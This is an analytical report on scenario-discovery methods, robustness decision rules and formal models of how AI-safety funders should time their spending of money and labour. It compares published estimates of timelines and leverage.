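Scenario discovery reduces the 23,508 simulation results to a few conditions that people can remember and argue about. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the standard version in 2010. The analyst labels each simulated future as a failure or a success, then looks for limits on a few uncertain inputs that together define a "box" containing mostly failures.

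Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, gives two measures of how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

Low coverage means that the box misses many of the plan's failures, while if density is low, the plan often succeeds under the conditions that are supposed to make it fail. Bryant's remaining criterion is interpretability, which falls as the number of boxes and conditions rises. These goals conflict because a bigger box usually catches more failures but also more successes, and an analyst who adds conditions to exclude the successes may end up with a scenario that nobody can explain.

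Most analysts search for boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) describe in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. PRIM starts with a box around all the cases. In a step called peeling, it tries trimming a thin slice off each side, keeps the trim that most improves the concentration of failures, and repeats. It then tests whether putting any slices back would help, a step called pasting. The method is "patient" because each slice is small, so one bad cut does limited damage.

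The EMA Workbench software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reanalyzes the data from Bryant and Lempert's 2010 article. The data come from a simulation of an energy policy and contain 882 cases, 89 of which are of interest (the equivalent of failures here). When PRIM peeled as far as it could, it found a box in which every case was a failure (100% density). But the box took six conditions to define and contained only 51% of all the failures (its coverage).

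The tutorial's author therefore went back to an earlier stage of the peeling and chose a box with four conditions. One of these, on the cost of cellulosic fuel, failed a significance test, and he dropped it. The final box had three conditions:

- the total supply of biomass was fairly small
- the backstop price of biomass was high
- demand responded only weakly to price.

The first box contained 95 cases, 68 of them failures, so its density was 72%. There were 89 failures in all, so its coverage was 76%. The author then looked for a second box to explain the other 21 failures but found none that met his standard.

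The tutorial also applies CART, a method that repeatedly splits the cases in two to form a decision tree, which helps show how far the answer depends on the algorithm. CART divided the same data into eight boxes. The best of them had a coverage of 61% and a density of 64%, and its two conditions were again a high backstop price and weakly responsive demand. This agreement is reassuring, though the two methods set somewhat different limits for the conditions.

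According to the 2018 conference presentation *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, PRIM tends to overfit, finding patterns that are accidents of the particular sample. It can also settle on a box that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

Boxes also fit some failures poorly. Suppose a reservoir runs dry whenever demand exceeds supply. The boundary between failure and success is then a diagonal line, which limits on demand or supply alone don't describe well. Analysts can rotate the axes so that the box limits a combination such as demand minus supply. This often gives higher coverage and density, but the combination may be hard to understand. A newer algorithm that makes diagonal cuts did not outperform PRIM and CART when ter Horst and colleagues tested it.

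### Whether the scenarios help people choose

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used two experiments and expert interviews to study how people judge such scenarios. In the experiments, users preferred the more accurate and simpler scenarios produced by rotating the axes, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar. By this standard, users would probably accept demand minus supply but might not accept a combination of rainfall and interest rates.

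The experts found traditional scenarios, which people write from judgement, easier to understand than computer-derived ones and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options.

These results concern what people prefer and find useful, but people can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. A test of what they choose is more informative. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. Some used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Only 5% of the available strategies held up in the worst cases, so participants were unlikely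 to pick one by luck. Those with scenarios paid more attention to the bad cases and chose robust strategies more often.

This is the better evidence of the two, but its measure of success somewhat favours scenarios. Someone who maximises expected value might reasonably have accepted a bad result in an unlikely case in return for more fish in the others. The experiment shows that scenarios move people towards robust choices, but supporters of the different rules disagree about whether those choices are better.

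### Why the rules rank options differently

The town in the example had only three plans and three futures. McPhail and colleagues examined how much the choice of rule matters in three more realistic cases. They compared ten measures of robustness on these sets of options:

- 72 plans for expanding the water supply of southern Adelaide, in 125 futures
- 19 policies for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, in 28 futures
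- 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, in 3,000 futures.

The score is the percentage of all pairs of options that two measures put in the same order. At 100% the measures always agree, and at 0% one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
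|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and best case only | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Equal-weight average and undesirable deviations | 67% | 92% | 11% | 87% | 78% |

("Undesirable deviations" adds up how far an option falls below its own median result in the worse half of futures.)

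McPhail and colleagues explain the pattern by breaking each rule into three operations. An analyst first decides whether to use raw results, regrets, or a pass or fail, then chooses whether to count all futures or only some, such as the worst. Finally, the analyst combines the results into one number, such as their average or spread. The third operation mattered most, and rules that combine results in a similar way usually agreed. The choice of futures can also matter a great deal, as the comparison of maximin with the best case shows.

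Whether the rules disagree also depends on the options. If one plan does better than another in every future, none of the rules in the town example will rank the worse plan higher. When each plan does better in some futures, the ranking can depend on the rule. This is why the same two measures could agree on 92% of pairs for flooding at Lake Como and 11% for irrigation. The climate projections reduce summer water by different amounts and at different times, so they affect some release policies more than others.

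Adelaide's low score of 46% has a simpler explanation, which is that maximin ranked many of the 72 plans as equal. These plans all had a reliability of zero in the worst future, meaning that supply failed to meet demand in every year, and maximin compares plans only by their results in that future. The score therefore doesn't show that the two rules recommended opposite plans.

A high agreement score doesn't guarantee that two measures favor the same plan. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so two measures with 95% agreement still differ on about 130 of them, possibly including the pair made up of the two leading plans. However, all the options came from earlier studies that had already filtered out the inferior ones. The rules would probably agree more often on an unfiltered list, because it would include more plans that lose in every future.

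The agreement scores don't cover satisficing, although RDM studies most often use some form of it. But McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two regret measures with two satisficing measures, which found that the choice of measure could significantly change the decision. It seems sensible for a planner to apply several rules and check whether they pick the same option before spending time on which rule is right.

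### Robustness or expected value

Critics of these methods often say that choosing which futures to include implicitly assigns them probabilities. In the town example, suppose an analyst splits the wet future into "wet" and "very wet" and enters the same benefits for both. The split changes nothing about the climate, but under equal weights it puts building nothing ahead of recycling, 65 to 62. Satisficing has the same problem because it counts futures. In the Colorado study, the percentage of futures in which a plan fails depends partly on how many flow sequences come from old records and how many from climate models.

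Maximin and minimax regret are not affected by this kind of duplication. But their results depend heavily on which extreme futures the analyst includes, and excluding a future as too far-fetched is a judgement about its probability.

Defenders of RDM reply that they use the futures to find the conditions under which a plan fails, and consider probabilities only at the end. *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems* (Lempert, 2002) describes an early version, which Lempert and a colleague used to compare carbon taxes alone with a combination of taxes and subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. A search algorithm picked 1,611 futures that were as different from one another as possible while each still reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000.

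They then mapped which policy did best at different probabilities of high climate damage and of market problems slowing the spread of new technology. Taxes alone did best if both probabilities were low, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination had fairly small regret where taxes alone were better, while taxes alone had fairly large regret where the combination was better. Readers could find their own beliefs on the map and see which policy did best under them. Finally, the researchers had a computer search for plausible futures that would overturn the conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

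This reply answers much of the objection, because people can postpone the argument about odds, and sometimes avoid it if everyone's beliefs lie in the same region of the map. But it does not make the range of futures neutral. The combination's larger region is also not evidence that it is more likely to be right, since the size of a region depends on how the analysts defined the axes. Similarly, a density of 72% means that 72% of the sampled cases inside a box were failures, not that the probability of failure is 72%.

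Maximin in particular can let one remote case decide everything. If someone adds a drought so severe that only desalination delivers anything, maximin recommends desalination, however good the alternatives are in all the other futures. If every plan fails in that drought, maximin can't rank them, which is close to what happened in Adelaide. One remedy is to ignore the most extreme results. McPhail and colleagues compared minimax regret with a version that uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum, and the two agreed on 96–98% of pairs in all three cases. So for regret, at least, the single worst future had little effect on the rankings. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst case is credible and irreversible.

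A stranger problem is that regret depends on which options are available. Suppose someone offers the town a contract to sell spare water, worth 130 million in a wet future and nothing in the others. Before the offer, minimax regret favoured recycling. The contract raises the best possible result in the wet future from 100 to 130, so recycling now falls short by up to 45, building nothing by up to 30, and the contract by up to 70. Minimax regret now favours building nothing over recycling because of a contract it tells the town to reject.

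This looks irrational, and it lets anyone who can add options manipulate the result. Analysts can reduce the problem by measuring regret against a fixed benchmark, or by checking whether the choice stays the same when they add and remove options. The check is particularly important in RDM, because revising the strategies means adding new ones. Even with the check, two honest analysts with different lists of options can still reach different conclusions.

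The most basic disagreement is about whether anyone needs these rules. A person who doubts every forecast can still assign a weight to each one, average them and maximise expected value. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. This approach also allows for caution, because someone who dreads a severe shortage can count it as far worse than the financial loss alone, and the average will reflect that.

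Suppose one adviser tells the town that the odds are 50% wet, 30% mixed and 20% dry, and another swaps the odds of wet and dry. Building nothing is best by the first adviser's odds, and recycling is best by the second's. If the town trusts them equally, it should average their odds to get 35% wet, 30% mixed and 35% dry, and recycling wins by about 53.6 to 53. If it gives the first adviser 60% of the weight, building nothing wins by 56 to about 55.9.

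As with Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, the choice depends on the weights. But the expected-value maximiser can reply that the two plans are almost tied in both calculations, so a small mistake in the weights would do the town little harm. This is a good reply if the town is a single decision-maker with some idea of whom to trust. It is weaker for a group whose members each trust a different adviser, because they have no shared weights to average with.

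RDM can help such a group by applying regret to sets of probabilities. If the town recycles, it loses 2.9 million in expected value by the first adviser's odds and nothing by the second's. If it builds nothing, it loses nothing by the first adviser's odds and 4 million by the second's. Recycling is a compromise that neither adviser would consider a very large loss. The group still has to agree on the table of benefits and on which advisers to take seriously.

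The two approaches sometimes lead to similar choices. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Myles Collins in which expected utility, a precautionary rule and RDM produced similar results. Kwakkel and Haasnoot cite another comparison, in which RDM and an economic optimisation produced different results. A single funder who is willing to state odds has good reason to start with expected value, and can use RDM to look for futures the model left out and plans nobody had thought of. For people who have to act together but can't agree on the odds, it makes more sense to start by looking for a plan with low regret under everyone's assumptions.

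## Formal models of when to spend money and labour

The decision rules in the previous section compare plans as if everyone had to choose once, but funders can keep money for later, and a community can have its people train others now and do research afterwards. A few formal models cover how much money and labour to use now and how much to hold back. They deal more with timing than with the division between technical, policy and field-building work, although one includes rough equivalents of the first two.

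### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the main considerations without equations. His reason for waiting is that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that policy work to regulate AI research mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on.

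Other kinds of work are worth more the sooner they happen. If a community is training the wrong sort of specialist, the sooner it finds out, the less training it wastes. Ord calls this kind of work course setting. Skills learned at the start of a career are useful for longer. Recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding many people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure of this last reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

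Ord used an expert survey to place most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by more research on specific risks. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract academics to the field. On these assumptions, field-building should take a large share of the early effort.

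That decade has passed, and Ord's current median date for transformative AI, 2038, is just 12 years away. By his own reasoning, the balance should therefore have moved towards direct work, even though 2038 is only a little earlier than the survey dates he used in 2014. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he urges governments and academics to hedge more against AI arriving early, but worries that professionals already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival. He still defends projects that compound, such as Giving What We Can, a charitable-giving organisation he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members.

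Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave Ord a reason to want more direct research now. Only people already in the field can help if AI comes early, whereas many others will have time to work on its safety if it comes late. Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later").

The argument depends on how quickly returns diminish. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, going from 10 to 20 is about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more unit of work is then worth roughly 1/x, where x is the total effort the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution. This gives:

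value of soon work ÷ value of later work = P × N × R

P is the probability of AI soon divided by the probability of AI later. N is how well people can aim work at the soon problem compared with the later one. R is the total effort the later problem will receive divided by the total for the soon problem. The median estimates Cotton-Barratt collected from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R. Multiplying these makes work on the soon problem about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one.

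This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, where effort on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. In that model, H replaces R, where H is the work already done on the later problem divided by the work already done on the soon one. The median for H was 3, so the ratio fell to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, making work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon one. He built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

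These medians come from five to eight people, who disagreed widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct-work model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. The odds have also changed since 2015. Ord's current median would make the two periods roughly equally likely, which would raise the results to 15 and 3 if nothing else had changed. But R and H should be lower now if most safety researchers work on systems that could arrive within a few years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) revisits this comparison with newer estimates of leverage.

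### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the most detailed model of the funder's problem. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest.

Research covers technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models that the community controls, so it is the nearest counterpart to technical work. Influence is the community's degree of control over AI development, through personal connections or legislation, and is the nearest counterpart to policy work. Field-building has no category of its own. Trained researchers count as research, community building can count as influence in the estimates of past spending, and persuading people to earn money and donate it is one way to grow the capital.

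With Cook's own estimates filled in, the three stocks change each year as follows:

change in money = r × money − x_R − x_I

change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = c × x_I^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. The return on investments, r, starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 give diminishing returns, so doubling spending adds only 23% to a year's gain in research and 15% to a year's gain in influence. Influence makes further influence easier to win, because people trust those with a good reputation. But half of any influence disappears in under three years, as the AI companies where the funder has contacts lose ground to others.

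The factor c represents competition from other people who want to influence AI developers. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

Research and influence together produce preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 × research^0.3 + 0.4 × influence^0.3)^(1/0.3)

In this formula research can replace influence only in part, so a funder with plenty of one gains more by adding the other. The probability of a good outcome if AGI arrives at a given time, Q, is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder then maximises the average of Q over the possible arrival dates:

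Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The constant l sets how steeply success rises with preparedness, and S₀ sets how much preparedness success requires. The function p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and the final factor is a 2% yearly discount for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

The funder may also get a warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, that AGI is a known time away. Cook guessed that the warning would come half a year ahead and that the funder could spend about 10% of the remaining money in that time. He expected poor returns, with exponents of 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, partly because people might panic and AI companies might shut outsiders out. The main results don't include the warning. Cook and Corlouer expected that adding one would lead the funder to hold more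 money back for it, but it raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook writes of his estimates for them, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer found the best spending schedule for nine combinations of timeline and difficulty. If AGI arrived in 2022, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard. Each cell below gives the average share of capital to spend per year until 2030, followed by how much the whole schedule improves the chance of success compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely.

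| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 37.6% | 18%; gain 18.4% | 15%; gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39.3% | 12%; gain 14.9% | 10%; gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12.3% | 6–8%; gain 5.85% | 5–9%; gain 1.55% |

(The ranges appear where the write-up gives different figures in different places.)

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, but were spending at most 3%. The 3% depends on a guess about how much money funders had reserved for AI. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, which Cook and Corlouer estimated was at most 2.6% of its capital for AI, assuming that a sixth of its total capital was reserved for that.

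The gains are relative, so a gain of 15% might raise a 28% chance of success to 32%. They vary 25-fold across the table. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 and thinks the problem is hard loses almost nothing by spending 4% a year, while one who expects it around 2030 and thinks the problem is moderately difficult loses a lot. The hard case with a 2030 median has the fastest spending but only a modest gain, presumably because the success curve is so shallow there that even a well-timed budget raises the chance of success only slightly.

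In all nine cases, research and influence each took roughly half of the spending, though spending on influence fell faster after 2030 as competition made influence expensive. No other model here comes as close to dividing money between technical and policy work, but the result is weak evidence for an even split. Cook and Corlouer warn that different diminishing returns could easily change the proportions. When they let research fully replace influence, nearly all the money went to research. The 0.6 weight on research also has no independent basis, because it depends on the units in which the model measures the two stocks.

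Cook and Corlouer also built a simpler model that is closer to the choice between field-building and direct work. The community has a stock of capacity (people, skills, trust and money) that at first grows by 40% a year. It can "crunch" by using up capacity on direct work, whose value soon fades. The best plan uses 5–10% of capacity each year with a median timeline of 2030, and no more than about 3% with a median of 2040 or 2050.

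The heaviest crunching begins after the most likely date for AGI. This follows from the model's assumptions, because waiting another year is better as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. One commenter found the result so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The assumed 40% growth is very fast for a community of skilled people, and the model assigns hardly any probability to AGI in the next few years. Anyone who takes seriously Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year would need a different distribution, and would start crunching much sooner.

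### Uncertain inputs and better timelines

In November 2022 Cook reran the main model with nearly all the inputs drawn from probability distributions and looked for simple spending rules that did well across the draws. The best fixed rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards.

These rates are still above what funders were spending, which was at most 3%, but they make the case for spending faster look less dramatic. The 4% benchmark in the earlier comparison already falls within the range of best fixed rates. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary. He also fixed the split between research and influence at 50:50, so the exercise doesn't test that split. Because he chose the distributions himself, the exercise is closer to maximising expected value with wide uncertainty than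 to minimax regret.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder would gain from better forecasts. It uses two timelines, one with a median of 2027 and one from Metaculus with a median of 2039, and compares the best spending schedule for a funder's mistaken beliefs with the best schedule for the corrected ones. According to Cook's summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the 2039 timeline to the 2027 one improves the chance of success by 40%, and one who moves the other way improves it by 20%.

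Cook's ranking of the two mistakes is hard to rely on. His worked example gives 20% and 35%. In his analysis, he concludes that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, but the summary implies the opposite. He was also less confident in these results than in the earlier ones.

His finding about small changes is more secure. Changing one's credence in the short timeline by less than ten percentage points brought little or no benefit, and a funder near even odds could move from 40% to 60% with very little effect on the schedule's value. This is usual near the top of a smooth curve, where a slightly wrong budget loses almost no value. It also makes disagreements like the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil somewhat less important. Their forecasts can favour different choices under Cotton-Barratt's rule, but a funder who can adjust spending gradually may lose little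 by being somewhat wrong about the odds.

### Errors and missing funders

The economist Philip Trammell, who has built his own models of when philanthropists should spend, commented on Cook and Corlouer's work after what he described as a quick skim. He thought a model of this kind was largely on the right track for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget, but that theirs contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. One was that the value of spending after the warning, relative to before it, depends on the unit used to measure money.

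The problem comes from using different exponents for the two periods. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on research. Measured in millions, that produces 100^0.3, or about 4.0, units of research a year before the warning and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, after it. Spending after the warning is then worth about a third as much as spending before it. Measured in billions, the same spending produces 0.1^0.3, or about 0.50, units before and 0.1^0.05, or about 0.89, after. Spending after the warning is then worth nearly twice as much as spending before it, although only the unit of money has changed.

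Cook accepted the error but replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning. He added that the lower exponent does reduce returns, as he intended, when money is measured in millions and the starting sum is thousands of those units. He planned to use the same exponent in both periods and multiply the later returns by a constant. His defence holds for the table of nine cases. The random-input version also avoids this problem, because it gives both periods the same returns. The results on how much a warning helps are less reliable, since their size still depends on the choice of millions as the unit.

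Trammell's other objection is harder to fix. A funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how others will respond, and the problem becomes game-theoretic if others spend less whenever that funder spends more. Trammell's own game-theoretic approach led to different conclusions. Cook thought people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have similar enough goals to be treated as one funder. That seems reasonable for two foundations that talk to each other, but less so when money also comes from governments, AI companies and many new donors.

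Another commenter suggested that funders may already be paying for every project they think does more good than harm, whereas in the model there is always another project worth funding at slightly lower returns. If good projects run out, spending 20% of capital in a year could fund harmful ones or give the community a reputation for wasting money. Cook and Corlouer themselves noted that funders had too few staff to vet proposals and too few projects that could absorb large sums.

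### Dickens's model and money left over

In Michael Dickens's earlier, simpler model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors decide once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it takes to make it safe. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, their benefit is the logarithm of their remaining money. Otherwise, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

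| Median time to AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | A peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is closer, but Dickens's highest rate is about the same as Cook and Corlouer's lowest. Much of the difference probably arises because money left when AGI arrives is worth nothing in Cook and Corlouer's model but can still do good in Dickens's. In an early draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best rate was much higher, reaching 100% of the budget at some points. A funder therefore has to decide how valuable leftover money would be before using either set of rates.

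Dickens also reran the model with labour in place of money. In this version, the community started with 1% of the labour it needed, capacity-building increased that labour by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into capacity-building until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens was unsure that the model represented labour properly, since a person who does research this year can also do it next year.

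The plan shows how strongly these models favour field-building when growth is fast and AGI is distant. It would leave the community with no research of its own if AGI came early, and it assumes people can learn to do safety research in a field where nobody is doing any.

### Spending after AI takes over research

Two papers from November 2026 model the period that Cook and Corlouer compress into the warning. The decision-maker is now a regulated AI company rather than a funder with savings, and it divides its computing power between improving AI, making it safe and serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an 18-month takeoff in which the company starts by devoting 5% of its computing power to safety.

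In Gan's main scenario, the company should divert extra computing power from customers to safety, and proportionally more of it early on. This is because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later model, and customers get more from each chip as the models improve. The plan cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during takeoff.

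Gan also used minimax regret to choose a constant division of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. This division did only slightly worse than one chosen with that knowledge, unless safety research also made AI more capable. This result is encouraging for anyone who has to commit early, but it covers only the technologies Gan tested.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens if nobody knows how productive safety research is. A regulator wants to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and delay no AI milestone by more than 12 months. In the paper's scenario, the final model's risk without protection would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the whole company worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, but it also needs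 some of its computing power for development. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both of the regulator's limits.

One workable plan is to do only safety research at first and then follow the normal development path. If a company starts that path a year late, its computing power will have quadrupled, so the path will take an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use some of the rest for safety. Gan finds Ord's trade-off here on a scale of months, because later safety research may be more productive but waiting leaves the earlier models unprotected.

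Both papers base their risk figures on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so the percentages illustrate a scenario rather than estimate the actual danger. The papers also leave out human researchers, policy staff and recruitment. They matter to a funder mainly because they suggest that safety work could still be very valuable during takeoff, if someone has already secured the computing power for it.

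### Which inputs are out of date

Several of Cook and Corlouer's 2022 inputs no longer hold. Their starting capital of $4 billion was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion, more than half of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after they published. In a 2025 talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of the nonprofit funding platform Manifund put safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and expected billions in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available soon. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with more money should spend a larger share of it each year, because it can reach the steep part of the success curve.

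The timelines are also out of date. In October 2022, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, and Cook and Corlouer's shortest case had a median of 2030, eight years away. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was also 2030, then four years away, and he now expects AI research to be fully automated before 2030. The fastest spending rates in the table may therefore be too slow for someone who shares his view.

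The price of influence may have changed most. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a dollar can achieve things in 2026 that it cannot in 2028, because the US administration is still forming its position on AI and candidates are deciding what to run on. The post gives no model, and donors hear this kind of argument before every election. But if the post is right, c is falling faster than Cook guessed, which would favour spending on policy now.

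It is less clear how research spending should change as AI systems take over more of the work. Cook and Corlouer modelled safety research and AI capabilities as independent. If AI makes safety research much cheaper in a few years, funders have a reason to save money for it. If AI already lets funders turn large sums into useful research without hiring and training people first, returns diminish more slowly than the model assumes, and funders should spend more now.

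## Estimates of how much work matters in early and late scenarios

Applying Cotton-Barratt's rule requires estimates of the odds of each scenario and of leverage, which is how much a year's work would change the outcome in that scenario. Forecasters have published many estimates of the odds, but few people have tried to quantify leverage, though it can reverse a choice just as easily as the odds can.

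The published estimates come from a small group of people who cite and comment on one another's work. Most of them describe their numbers as guesses.

### Why leverage might differ

The researcher Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, collects arguments on both sides. Four of them favour acting as if AI will come early. One is option value, because people can switch from short-timeline plans to longer ones more easily than the reverse. The others are:

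- **Neglectedness.** Fewer people will ever get the chance to work on safety if AI comes soon, so each of them contributes more. Most of the world also isn't taking a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously.
- **Predictability.** It is easier to guess how companies will build advanced AI, and which countries will lead, if it happens within a few years.
- **Risk concentrated early.** Someone who is fairly optimistic overall may think that most catastrophes happen on unusually short timelines. Suppose AI has a one in five chance of arriving early, and the risk is 40% if it does and 5% if it doesn't (invented figures). The early case then contributes 8 percentage points of risk and the late case 4, so two-thirds of the danger lies in the earliest fifth of timelines.

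Other arguments favour the late case. Many people in the field are junior and will be more useful in ten years, when they have more skills, connections and credentials. Some work has to happen in sequence, such as international agreements that need many steps, or movements that grow exponentially. Anyone who thinks the current US administration is unlikely to regulate AI for safety may see better political openings after it leaves office. Delaney adds that the best futures may be easier to reach if society has longer to prepare, unless the extra time lets autocracies take the lead.

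His last argument for the late case is about the odds of success. A pessimist may think that early AI almost guarantees disaster, and so prefer to work on the scenarios in which people have a decent chance. This seems to contradict the argument about risk concentrated early, but both follow from an S-shaped success curve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's model. On that curve, a little extra preparedness raises the chance of success in proportion to:

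q × (1 − q)

Here q is the chance of success without the extra work. The extra work has the greatest effect when q is 50%, where the effect is about 2.8 times as large as at 90% and 5.3 times as large as at 5%. An optimist who puts q at 50% for early AI and 90% for late AI should therefore favour the early case, while a pessimist who puts it at 5% for early AI and 50% for late AI should favour the late one. Two people with the same timelines can disagree about which case to work on because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

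Delaney finds the arguments for prioritizing early scenarios a bit stronger and suggests focusing on roughly 30th-percentile timelines. The date this implies depends on the forecast. For someone who gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, the 30th percentile falls around the middle of 2029 at the latest. For Ord's forecast of transformative AI, it falls between 2031 and 2038.

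### Forethought's three dates

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill gave numerical estimates for part of this question. They compared scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a current American company probably automates it first, takeoff is fast, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, people have had a decade to get used to AI at roughly the 2026 level, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

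Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future:

takeover impact = fall in the probability of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

trajectory impact = rise in the value of that future × probability that there is no takeover

Technical work to keep AI systems under control mostly has takeover impact, while work to stop a small group from using AI to stage a coup mostly has trajectory impact. Averting a takeover achieves less if the future goes badly for some other reason. People often overlook this when they argue about leverage, and consider only how much risk they can remove.

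The authors therefore estimate the value of a future without takeover, on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. They treat this value as the chance of avoiding four further dangers, and each author gave separate estimates. Each probability assumes that people have avoided the dangers in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
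|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

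Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Values are "good enough" if they would lead people who reflected well to a near-best future. Reflection fails if, for example, people lock in their values too early. Aggregation fails if groups with different values can't reach compromises that benefit them all.

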